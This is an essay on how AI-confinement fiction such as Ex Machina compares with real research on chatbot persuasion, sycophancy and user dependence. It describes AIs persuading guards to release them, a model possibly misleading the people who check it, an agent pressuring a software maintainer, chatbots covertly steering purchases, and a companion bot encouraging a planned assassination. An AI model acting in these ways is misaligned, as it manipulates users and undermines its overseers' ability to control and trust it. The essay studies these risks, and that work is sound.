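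Scalzi also expected AI on screen to lose its power and terror once people knew real AI, and films to start showing machines that confidently give terrible advice. He thought this would take time because culture changes slowly. It is a reasonable guess about audiences, but it depends on real AI staying ridiculous.

The novelist L. R. Lam objected instead to how fiction shows where AI comes from. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Lam says that stories often give an AI a single inventor, though science is much more collaborative, and that this creates a wrong impression about power. Nathan in *Ex Machina* is an obvious example of the lone inventor. This part of the film failed as a prediction, since even WebGPT, a fairly small project, took a whole team.

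Lam also worries that conscious machines in fiction lead people to overestimate language models and trust their output without checking it. In the same article, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, explains that stories encourage this because an AI character has to be able to talk to the other characters, which reinforces people's habit of taking fluent talk as a sign of intelligence. Confinement fiction probably does this more than most, because a confined AI can do little except talk. Singler attributes the effect to human nature rather than blaming the stories, since people both tell stories and listen to them.

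These critics rarely asked whether a story's AI was connected to anything. One exception, the Irish Times critic (2024), revisited Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), about a robot boy, and found "no sense of the internet" in its twenty-second century. The critic thought *The Terminator* was more accurate about machines escaping human control, but found Spielberg's decaying society and ruined climate the more plausible future overall.

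One reason for the silence may be that the most famous film AIs were never locked up. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft and turns off the crew's life support. In 2023, the investor and writer M. G. Siegler used such films to predict what would follow Sydney, Bing's chatbot. First, chatbots would affect the world through people, which he called the *Her* scenario. Next they would operate machinery without human help, as HAL does, and finally they would act physically, as the Terminator does. Two years later, in *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited*, he thought that agents had brought the HAL stage, though he didn't mean anything sinister by it. He had also compared Sydney with Dolores, the robot in the television series *Westworld* who breaks free of her programming. Sydney did not break free, and Siegler notes that it hardly became popular.

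Connecting chatbots to other software made some old stories look more accurate, but it made the idea of an AI confined to a sealed room look wrong. Fredrik deBoer told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Why AI stories are more about humans than about machines*, that people are bad at forecasting. The article gives Philip K. Dick as an example. His fiction about arresting people before they commit crimes resembles later police software, but he also expected flying cars.

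### The argument that science fiction ignores machine learning

Jo Lindsay Walton, a researcher at the University of Sussex who also edits a journal of science-fiction criticism, argues in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (*SFRA Review*, January 2024) that science fiction may be an especially bad place to think about AI. Walton looks mainly at short stories from the previous decade.

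Walton's article opens with a parable. Someone who lives near daily massacres discovers a popular kind of story in which readers are meant to sympathise with the weapons. The storytellers say it is mostly for fun, but there is also a serious question: what if we lost control of the weapons? Walton thinks stories about AI are rather like this, because the AI industry already widens inequality, uses up energy and minerals, and supplies armies, while the stories are about whether the machines have feelings and will rebel.

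Most AI now in use, including language models, relies on machine learning. A developer runs an algorithm over a large amount of data, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output comes close enough to a chosen standard. Walton dislikes the idea that models teach themselves, because people choose the data, the standard and what to do with the result. Hardly any of this appears in the fiction. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots who build a space elevator and then revolt.

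Other writers borrow the ideas but muddle them. A machine-learning model is hard to interpret because nobody can easily turn its numbers into reasons. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the robot narrator's brain to understand how she thinks, but Klara reflects on herself and can explain what she does, so she is only as opaque as a person. Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023) has a language model that holds the complete text of everything it was given, which real models generally don't. Walton thinks such mistakes are worse in fiction than they look, because an author can make anything true inside a story, and when the invention matches a false belief that readers already hold, the story reinforces that belief.

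Walton finds better stories too. Some deal with life under automated decisions, though they tend to be about "the algorithm" or "the platform" rather than AI. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), the main character keeps uploading pictures of local petty crime so that the police will send more resources to the area. Nancy Kress and Ken Liu imagine advances in machine learning without making the machines conscious, and several of the most striking examples come from Chinese writers. But Walton thinks these authors succeed in spite of the genre.

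Walton calls the problem DARK, short for "Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge", and compares it to a charming, half-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field. When someone mentions a new finding, the expert takes it for a beginner's mistake and corrects it so confidently that better-informed people start to doubt themselves. In the same way, twentieth-century authors worked out a rich set of ideas about AI before there was much of it, and later authors fit new events into those ideas instead of learning from the events. Walton accepts that the expert still knows things worth hearing, and that ChatGPT might change the fiction quickly, perhaps before the article was in print.

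Walton anticipates the reply that many of these stories are only for fun, or use robots to write about slavery, racism and work, but doesn't think they can be trusted on those subjects either. Walton's example is Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), in which a drone tries to recruit factory robots for an uprising. Walton reads it as an engaging story that makes some stale ideas about naive left-wing activists seem more convincing than they should.

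The evidence is one critic's reading of a few dozen stories, with no count of how many leave machine learning out, and the list of exceptions is fairly long. The standard is also hard to meet, because authors can fail it by ignoring the technology or by getting it slightly wrong. Walton is most convincing about harms that have no human equivalent, such as biased decisions made on a huge scale or the carbon emissions from training a model. A plot about a rebellious machine hides these harms and the fact that they fall mostly on people with little power.

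The argument works less well for chatbots. Roose had tested half a dozen of them and knew that they predict words, but Sydney still upset him because it wrote like a jealous person. A story in which a machine persuades a man at least describes the right kind of event. It is also less clear now that loss of control is a distraction, given what models did in 2026.

Walton mainly argues that the stories are obsolete as warnings, because they teach people to watch for a revolt when they should be watching the people who own the machines. The old plot still seems to work as drama. Hewitt's language model also escapes control and turns on its makers, and Walton observes that Hewitt needs only a few light touches to bring this about because readers know the pattern so well.

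### Warnings that people enjoyed

About two weeks after Roose's article, Tom Gammarino argued in *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) that audiences may instead have liked the stories too much. A friend had complained that nobody seemed to remember Skynet, but Gammarino doubted that people in the technology industry had forgotten. He thought they had taken in the excitement of such stories and dismissed the warnings.

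Gammarino borrows the director François Truffaut's remark that every film about war ends up in favour of war because it makes war thrilling. He sees a similar effect in stories about AI, which show readers how impressive it would be even as they warn against building it. He quotes Nathan's line in *Ex Machina* that the arrival of strong AI was a question of "when, not if", and suggests that science fiction writers are unpaid research staff for technology companies. The only truly anti-AI story he can think of is Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which humans destroyed the thinking machines thousands of years before the plot begins, leaving none to admire.

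In Gammarino's view, the warning is still correct, but the drama of the stories made it ineffective. He gives no evidence that a film swayed any developer, and OpenAI's stated reasons for its decisions were ordinary ones about usefulness. But his argument explains how a warning can be famous and have little effect, while the claim that the stories are obsolete does not.

Two people Stone interviewed think the warning was always about the wrong danger. Ted Chiang, whose story became the film *Arrival*, finds it implausible that AI will turn on humanity, and thinks people who expect this are giving machines the values of start-up founders who put growth above everything else. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worries more about privacy, the environmental impact of data centres, and chatbots that encourage people to kill themselves. Bengio disagrees with them about the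 danger, but he too thinks it differs from the fiction. He says an AI doesn't have to be conscious to be a threat, and that because its abilities improve unevenly, there may never be a single moment when it becomes as intelligent as a human.

That last point counts against the many stories that depend on a machine becoming conscious. It counts less against *Ex Machina*, because Ava's plan would work just as well if she felt nothing.

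### *Ex Machina* after ten years

*Ex Machina* reached American cinemas in April 2015, and by its tenth anniversary hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. The critics who revisited it that spring were kinder to it than Scalzi or Walton had been to AI stories in general, but they praised it for different things.

The warmest assessment came from a writer for the culture website InBetweenDrafts, whose *‘Ex Machina’ at 10* (2025) found the film even more relevant than it had been a decade earlier because of how Ava manipulates Caleb. She flatters him, mirrors him and works out what he wants to hear, instead of threatening him. The writer saw the same method in chatbots that imitate empathy and in software that recommends what to buy and how to feel. The essay is a little inconsistent about who is to blame. It first presents the seductive AI as the most dangerous kind, then describes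 Ava as a survivor who had to lie because of the men who built her cage, and concludes that the real threat is the people who own technology companies.

This is also one of the few pieces to mention confinement, though the writer soon sets the idea aside, saying the machine no longer needs to break out of the laboratory because people are unlocking the door themselves. The writer then reverses the image and puts the users in Nathan's compound. Taken literally, this means the film was wrong about who is confined. The film's warning holds only if the viewer treats the glass wall as a metaphor.

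Leo Field gave a more mixed verdict in April 2025 in Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper. He thought *Ex Machina*'s account of how men treat women was as strong as ever. Nathan controls Ava openly, while Caleb is kind to her because he believes she has feelings for him. But Field thought the film's picture of AI had dated in the ten years since its release, though Garland had described the story as taking place ten minutes from now. In 2015 people feared that humanlike robots would replace humanity, and by 2025 they feared that film studios would use AI to replace artists. Field's examples include the AI-generated posters for *Civil War* (2024), which Garland also directed.

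In an anniversary piece for Inverse, an entertainment and science site, the writer called *Ex Machina* a simple, effective thriller that had stayed relevant. The writer connected its relevance with the students and newspaper columnists who were rushing to "deify" ChatGPT. The comparison fits because Caleb is a clever man who is too ready to believe in the machine in front of him.

So critics thought the manipulation, the believing user and the owner with too much power had lasted. None of them praised the film for its locked doors, and only InBetweenDrafts explained why the doors no longer mattered. This is some evidence that confinement was the part the story could most easily do without. But critics may also have said little about the doors because they usually write about characters and themes. Three short pieces, one by a student, don't establish how audiences in general now see the film.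 They do suggest that it still worked as drama for people who used chatbots, which is not what one would expect from Scalzi's argument.

Garland's remarks in 2025 put him closest to the critics who blamed the owner. A decade earlier he had taken Ava's side so openly that Engadget titled its interview *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (2015). In April 2025, after ChatGPT became able to copy the styles of famous artists, he spoke to BroBible for *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability*. He compared AI's arrival in the arts to the tide coming in, and thought people's feelings about it would make little difference. "To me, the problem is not actually AI itself," he said. He blamed the people who run the companies, whom he described as unelected, accountable to nobody, convinced of their own omniscience and, in some cases, mad.

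Garland had said something similar about technology companies in 2015, so his opinion of them had hardened more than it had changed. But he was no longer enthusiastic about the AIs themselves. He had once hoped they would outlive people as children outlive their parents, and now he talked about them as something that happens to people, like the weather.

That June, in Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), he explained where the hostility came from. He had heard rich technologists propose theories he considered religious, such as the idea that the universe is a simulation, and noticed that they treated their wealth as proof of genius and cast themselves as Jesus. His dismay led him to write *Devs*, his 2020 television series about a secretive technology company. He recalled including a line about people who make enormous decisions about the future but know very little about the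 past.

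## Persuasion: from one guard to millions of users

The critics who returned to *Ex Machina* thought its portrayal of manipulation had aged better than its portrayal of confinement. But Ava has only one man to manipulate, and he can open the door and suspects she may be doing so. She has to persuade him completely, because partly persuading him would leave her locked in. A public chatbot talks to millions of people, most of whom are not on their guard. None of them can release it, but it could influence what they believe, how they spend their money and how they vote.

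NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one evening in September 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. If a chatbot shifted his opinion slightly, he might not notice, and the shift would matter mainly because so many other people use chatbots this way.

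### The arithmetic of many conversations

Suppose an AI has a probability p of persuading any one person it talks to. If it talks to n people and their reactions are independent, it fails with all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so it persuades at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the AI's chance of persuading any one person, is 0.1%, a single guard will almost certainly resist. But the chance that at least one person gives in is about 50% among 700 people and about 99.3% in a small town of 5,000.

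The formula assumes that p is the same for everyone. This is false but fairly harmless, because if some people are easier to persuade than others and the average stays the same, the chance of at least one success is, if anything, higher. The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful. Copies of one model will tend to use similar arguments, and an argument that fails on the first person may fail on the next 4,999 for the same reason. In the extreme case, where everybody would react identically, the chance stays at 0.1% however many people the AI talks to.

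The formula also fits the old story better than the new situation. It gives the chance of at least one success, and one success is enough only if any of the n people can open the door. A company might be in that position if any of its 5,000 employees could give away an important password. Some individuals also control something smaller than an AI's release, like the software maintainer whom an agent tried to pressure. But no single ChatGPT user can release it, and one changed vote rarely decides an election.

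For votes and money, the expected number of successes, n times p, is more useful. If p is 0.1%, that is only five people out of 5,000, but 1.2 million of the 1.2 billion who use ChatGPT each week. We would need experiments to find out whether p is anywhere near 0.1%, and for what kind of request.

### Experiments on political opinions

Yudkowsky's five AI-box games couldn't show how often talk alone succeeds. Researchers have since run much larger experiments, mostly about politics.

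Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

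The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all the versions tested. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word argument it had written, and the difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. This gives some support to the assumption in confinement fiction that a guard who talks to the AI is in more danger than one who only reads its output.

Ava persuades Caleb by finding out that he is lonely and adapting to him, but when the researchers gave models information about the person they were talking to, the persuasive effect grew by less than half a point. They also compared several rhetorical strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. The most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

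Many of these facts were wrong. Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

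### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

The same research group then compared models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 typed conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

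In the first three experiments, which used ten British policy proposals, the models beat every group of human persuaders. The groups included 132 ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which positions to argue for, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

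| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | Additional shift from the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These are averages on a 100-point scale, so a lead of 4.6 points does not mean the models converted 4.6% more people. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

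Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour training sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

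The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held them to about the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write roughly 54 words, while an unrestricted model produced nearly 300 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. So the models seem to have won mainly by supplying more material than a person can type.

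The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

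Giving away a pound risks little, but it is an action, and persuading people to act seems to be a separate problem from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier pair of experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Opening a door is also an action, so it is risky to infer from the opinion studies what a guard would do.

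Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman in general. The debate results fit this prediction, at least for typed conversations between strangers. In the confinement stories, by contrast, the persuasive AI is usually far more intelligent than its guard. The models that beat the debaters were commercial ones that anyone could use.

### How much is left outside an experiment

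Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donors received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

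Other studies found the same pattern over shorter periods. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after talking for five minutes to a chatbot about how Republicans think, but most of the change had gone within a week. Fading is a serious limit on changing votes, because an election may be months away, but it would matter much less for a confined AI, whose guard has to open the door only once.

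Getting people to talk to a chatbot in the first place is harder still. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) first reports a survey experiment on a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds also did about as well as a chatbot.

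They then tried to recruit people outside a survey, with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with the chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. If the 5-point effect applied to those 73, the advertisement would have produced between three and four lasting changes of mind, or about 0.04% of the people who saw it. With that as p, the formula still gives a nearly 90% chance of persuading at least one of 5,000 people, but the expected number persuaded is only about two.

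Campaigns in the 2026 midterms had similar response rates. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million text messages and held over 35,000 conversations, a little more than one for every hundred messages. He was pleased, and for a campaign short of volunteers this may be good value. Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter by chatbot at $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary advertising. They assumed that the video would lose 99% of its effect outside a survey and the chatbot none, so the comparison is not very reliable.

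Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that studies of persuasion focus too much on how well a message works on each person who sees it and too little on how many people see it. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect fears about AI persuasion "to outstrip reality" because most people will still read little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to produce.

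These are good reasons to doubt that a campaign could use chatbots to change millions of strangers' minds. They apply less to the companies that run the chatbots, because their users start the conversations. Nobody had to pay Johnson to discuss his ballot. If 1.2 billion people already talk to ChatGPT every week, OpenAI doesn't have to get people to start a conversation, which is where the advertisement on Meta failed.

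### Whether companies do the persuading

One objection to comparing these systems with Ava is that she has her own reason to persuade Caleb, whereas a chatbot argues for whatever its owner or customer wants. If so, the concern should be with advertisers, campaigns and technology companies, a view close to Walton's complaint about AI fiction.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers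 told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

So the instruction to sell caused most of the effect, and replacing the search page with a conversation did little by itself. Fewer than one in four of the people the chatbot was steering reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told it to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only about one in seven noticed. The readers also seem to have liked their choices. When offered $1 in place of the book, they kept it about as often as people who had used the search page, and most of those who kept it still wanted it after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

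The researchers built this shop themselves, so their results show what a company could do, not what any company has done. But the incentive is easy to see. In January 2024, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Albert Fox Cahn wrote in *Chatbots and Human Conversation*, on Schneier on Security, that the major chatbots did not yet change how they talked to suit their owners' business, though market pressure might push them that way. Two years later, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. In response, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders pointed out in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, also on Schneier on Security, that a user who gets a hotel recommendation can't tell whether the hotel paid for it. Altman, who had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", now promised that it need not damage trust.

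Politics also supports the objection. Campaigns give their texting chatbots approved material, and most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are talking to an AI. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, a report on the 2025 persuasion studies, Myers and Rosenbluth note that some chatbots, including Elon Musk's Grok, openly aim to reflect their owners' views. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies that make them could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

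The objection is right about motive, as far as the evidence goes, because a person chose the model's goal in all of these persuasion experiments. The objection is also close to what Garland now says about the people who run technology companies, and it fits Nathan, who chose Caleb as somebody Ava could persuade.

But it doesn't cover influence that nobody intends. Before the midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven widely used chatbots and AI search tools real voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of the voting questions, the worst result NPR reported. Anthropic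 replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because of how the researchers had connected to it, though the nonprofit had compared the two ways of connecting and found similar results. An error such as giving people in Michigan the wrong registration deadline seems unintended, since it has no obvious beneficiary.

The objection also leaves open what happens if a model acquires a goal of its own. An owner's instructions direct a model's persuasive ability but don't create all of it, so a model pursuing its own goal could use the same ability. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that such a model could mislead the people whose job is to check it, which is the nearest modern equivalent of persuading the guard, but they did not test this.

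### Whether a warned guard would give in

The experiments support the more modest half of Yudkowsky's claim, that text on a screen can change what people think and do, including people who initially disagreed. They provide much less evidence about a guard, who knows that the AI is trying to get out and whose whole job is to refuse.

Warnings had little effect in some studies. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled each one "Sponsored". Of that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

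Participants also knew they were talking to an AI in a study of the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* reports that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, cautioned that saying how one would vote is different from voting.

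One in 25 is forty times the value of p in the example above, but it would be a mistake to use it for a guard. A reader who takes a sponsored book loses almost nothing and may get a good book. A voter who changes sides in a survey has broken no promise and can change back. None of the participants had committed beforehand to refusing, as Yudkowsky's opponents had, or had reason to think that giving in would be a disaster. A real guard's p could be much lower than any of these figures, and nobody has measured it.

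Unlike the participants, the guard could also accept only short, slow messages. This would probably remove much of the models' lead over the debaters, which came largely from producing text quickly. He would still face something about as persuasive as a champion debater. Yudkowsky won three games without a speed advantage, since he typed by hand, but his games lasted at least two hours, while the debate conversations had a median length of 14 minutes.

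A user of an AI risk forum asked ChatGPT for five strategies that Yudkowsky might have used against his guards, with tactics for each, and then for a dialogue in which the guard lets the AI out. The user found the dialogue naive but the strategies plausible, and thought that with further development they might work on the user personally. Another person tried something similar, and the guard gave in easily. When he asked for a guard who properly understood security, ChatGPT wrote one who refused to the end. He concluded that ChatGPT had written whichever ending he asked for.

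That seems right. ChatGPT was writing about an escape because a user wanted to read about one, just as the models in the experiments argued for policies because researchers had told them to. None of this work tested whether a model would try, unprompted, to persuade anyone to release it.

Nearly all of this research also measured a single short conversation between strangers. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel a relationship with them, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Caleb becomes attached to Ava over a series of sessions. Many people who use chatbots have been talking to the same one for years.

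## Dependence: from the lonely guard to the attached user

In *Ex Machina*, Ava plays on Caleb's loneliness until he wants her to be free for his own sake as well as hers. Dependence adds to persuasion in confinement fiction because a guard who has come to need the AI loses something if he refuses to free it.

Some users have become dependent on real chatbots without being in an isolated house and, as far as anyone knows, without the chatbots planning it. Loneliness seems to make dependence more likely but isn't necessary, and most users don't become dependent.

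### Attachment without a plan

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but when she first tried it at work, she typed a few comments and then asked him to leave the room. James Vincent retells the story in a 2024 essay on AI companions for the London Review of Books, and describes Weizenbaum's shock that such a simple program could affect "quite normal people" so quickly.

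Blake Lemoine may be the closest real counterpart to Caleb. Google had asked Lemoine, a senior engineer, to evaluate its language model LaMDA, and suspended him in 2022 after he announced that LaMDA might be sentient. In transcripts he shared with colleagues, LaMDA wrote that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. Vincent points out that Lemoine had asked it what it was afraid of and assured it that people cared about it. As with Sydney, stories in the training data could have supplied the expected reply. Like Caleb, Lemoine took the side of the machine he was examining, but LaMDA was not locked in a room from which he could free it.

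Companion apps sell this kind of attachment. Replika, which had more than two million users when Vincent wrote, advertises its chatbots as always on the user's side. A new user names and designs a character, which then paces up and down a bare white room "like a prisoner" until the user starts a conversation. Users can buy it furniture and clothes, or earn them by talking to it every day and sharing photos. So the image of the confined AI survives in the app's visual design, and the app makes money when users keep coming back.

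The best-known extreme case involves Replika. On Christmas morning 2021, guards at Windsor Castle found 19-year-old Jaswant Chail in the grounds with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this "very wise" and later told him he would succeed.

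People often cite the case as a warning about persuasive AI, but Vincent gives reasons for caution. Chail had heard voices and talked to "angels" since he was young, and he believed that Sarai was one of them. After he received antipsychotic medication in hospital, all the angels stopped talking to him, including Sarai. A court jailed him for nine years for treason. Sarai seems to have encouraged an intention that Chail already had. That is still bad, but Sarai only had to agree with him, while an AI that talks a reluctant guard into something has to overcome resistance.

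Vincent doubts that AI companions will trap people in general. The apps compete with video games and social media, and he found that regular users discuss their limitations quite clearly. Many said they had turned to a chatbot because they were lonely or people close to them had let them down. These accounts partly support Garland's choice of a lonely guard, but they also suggest that some users know what they are getting and find it better than nothing.

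### How many teenagers have companions

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey used a nationally representative sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, who answered in April and May 2025. These figures circulated widely, but they relied on a broad definition that included ChatGPT or Claude if the teenager used them as companions, and role-playing with characters from a favourite game.

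The more detailed answers look less like dependence. A third of all the teenagers used companions for some social purpose, including practising conversation, and 8% or 9% used them for each of the closest kinds, friendship and romance. Users' most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). Fewer than one in ten said a companion made them feel less lonely. Four in five spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent more time with the companions. But a third of users had at some point taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person.

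In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the group's chief executive, James Steyer, described a generation "replacing human connection with machines". The survey doesn't show that, and Robb and Mann themselves wrote that most teenagers approach companions pragmatically. They were still worried, because a small share of all teenagers can be a lot of vulnerable people, and their organisation wants companions banned for minors. On a narrower question, the Pew Research Center found a much smaller number, with 12% of American teenagers turning to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

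### Chatbots that flatter

Sarai's readiness to agree is an extreme form of what researchers call sycophancy, a common tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

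The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Some talked to a flattering model and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

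In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply to an imaginary dispute. Replies in a warm, human-like style affected their judgement no more than replies in a neutral style. Being told that the reply came from a person rather than an AI didn't change their judgement either, although it made them trust the reply more. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's face, clothes and manner do much to win Caleb over, but the experiments suggest that, for advice at least, agreeing with people may matter more than charming them.

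Ben Tappin, who worked on some of the persuasion experiments, objects to the conclusion that flattering chatbots are harmful. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, he argues that whether they are harmful depends on what people would otherwise have done. The humans in the 49% comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one experiment, the researchers told the disapproving model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Somebody who has quarrelled with a colleague would more likely complain to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them at least as much as a chatbot does.

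He makes the same point about loneliness. In one experiment he describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the model and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness about equally, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. But the researchers did not compare the model with time with friends or family, and Tappin calls the study "distinctly imperfect".

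His objection is a good one against the claim that chatbots leave people worse off overall. Cheng and colleagues accept that they had no neutral comparison, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The objection matters less for dependence, because a company deciding how its chatbot should behave is choosing between a more flattering and a less flattering version. The experiments compared those two options, and people preferred the flattering one. But the study measured only a stated intention to return after one conversation, so "promotes dependence" in its title goes further than its data.

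### Letting the model decide

Caleb ends up acting on Ava's account of Nathan instead of his own judgement. To see how often users hand their judgement to a chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for conversations that could reduce a person's control over their own life by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the model's, or leading them to act against their own values.

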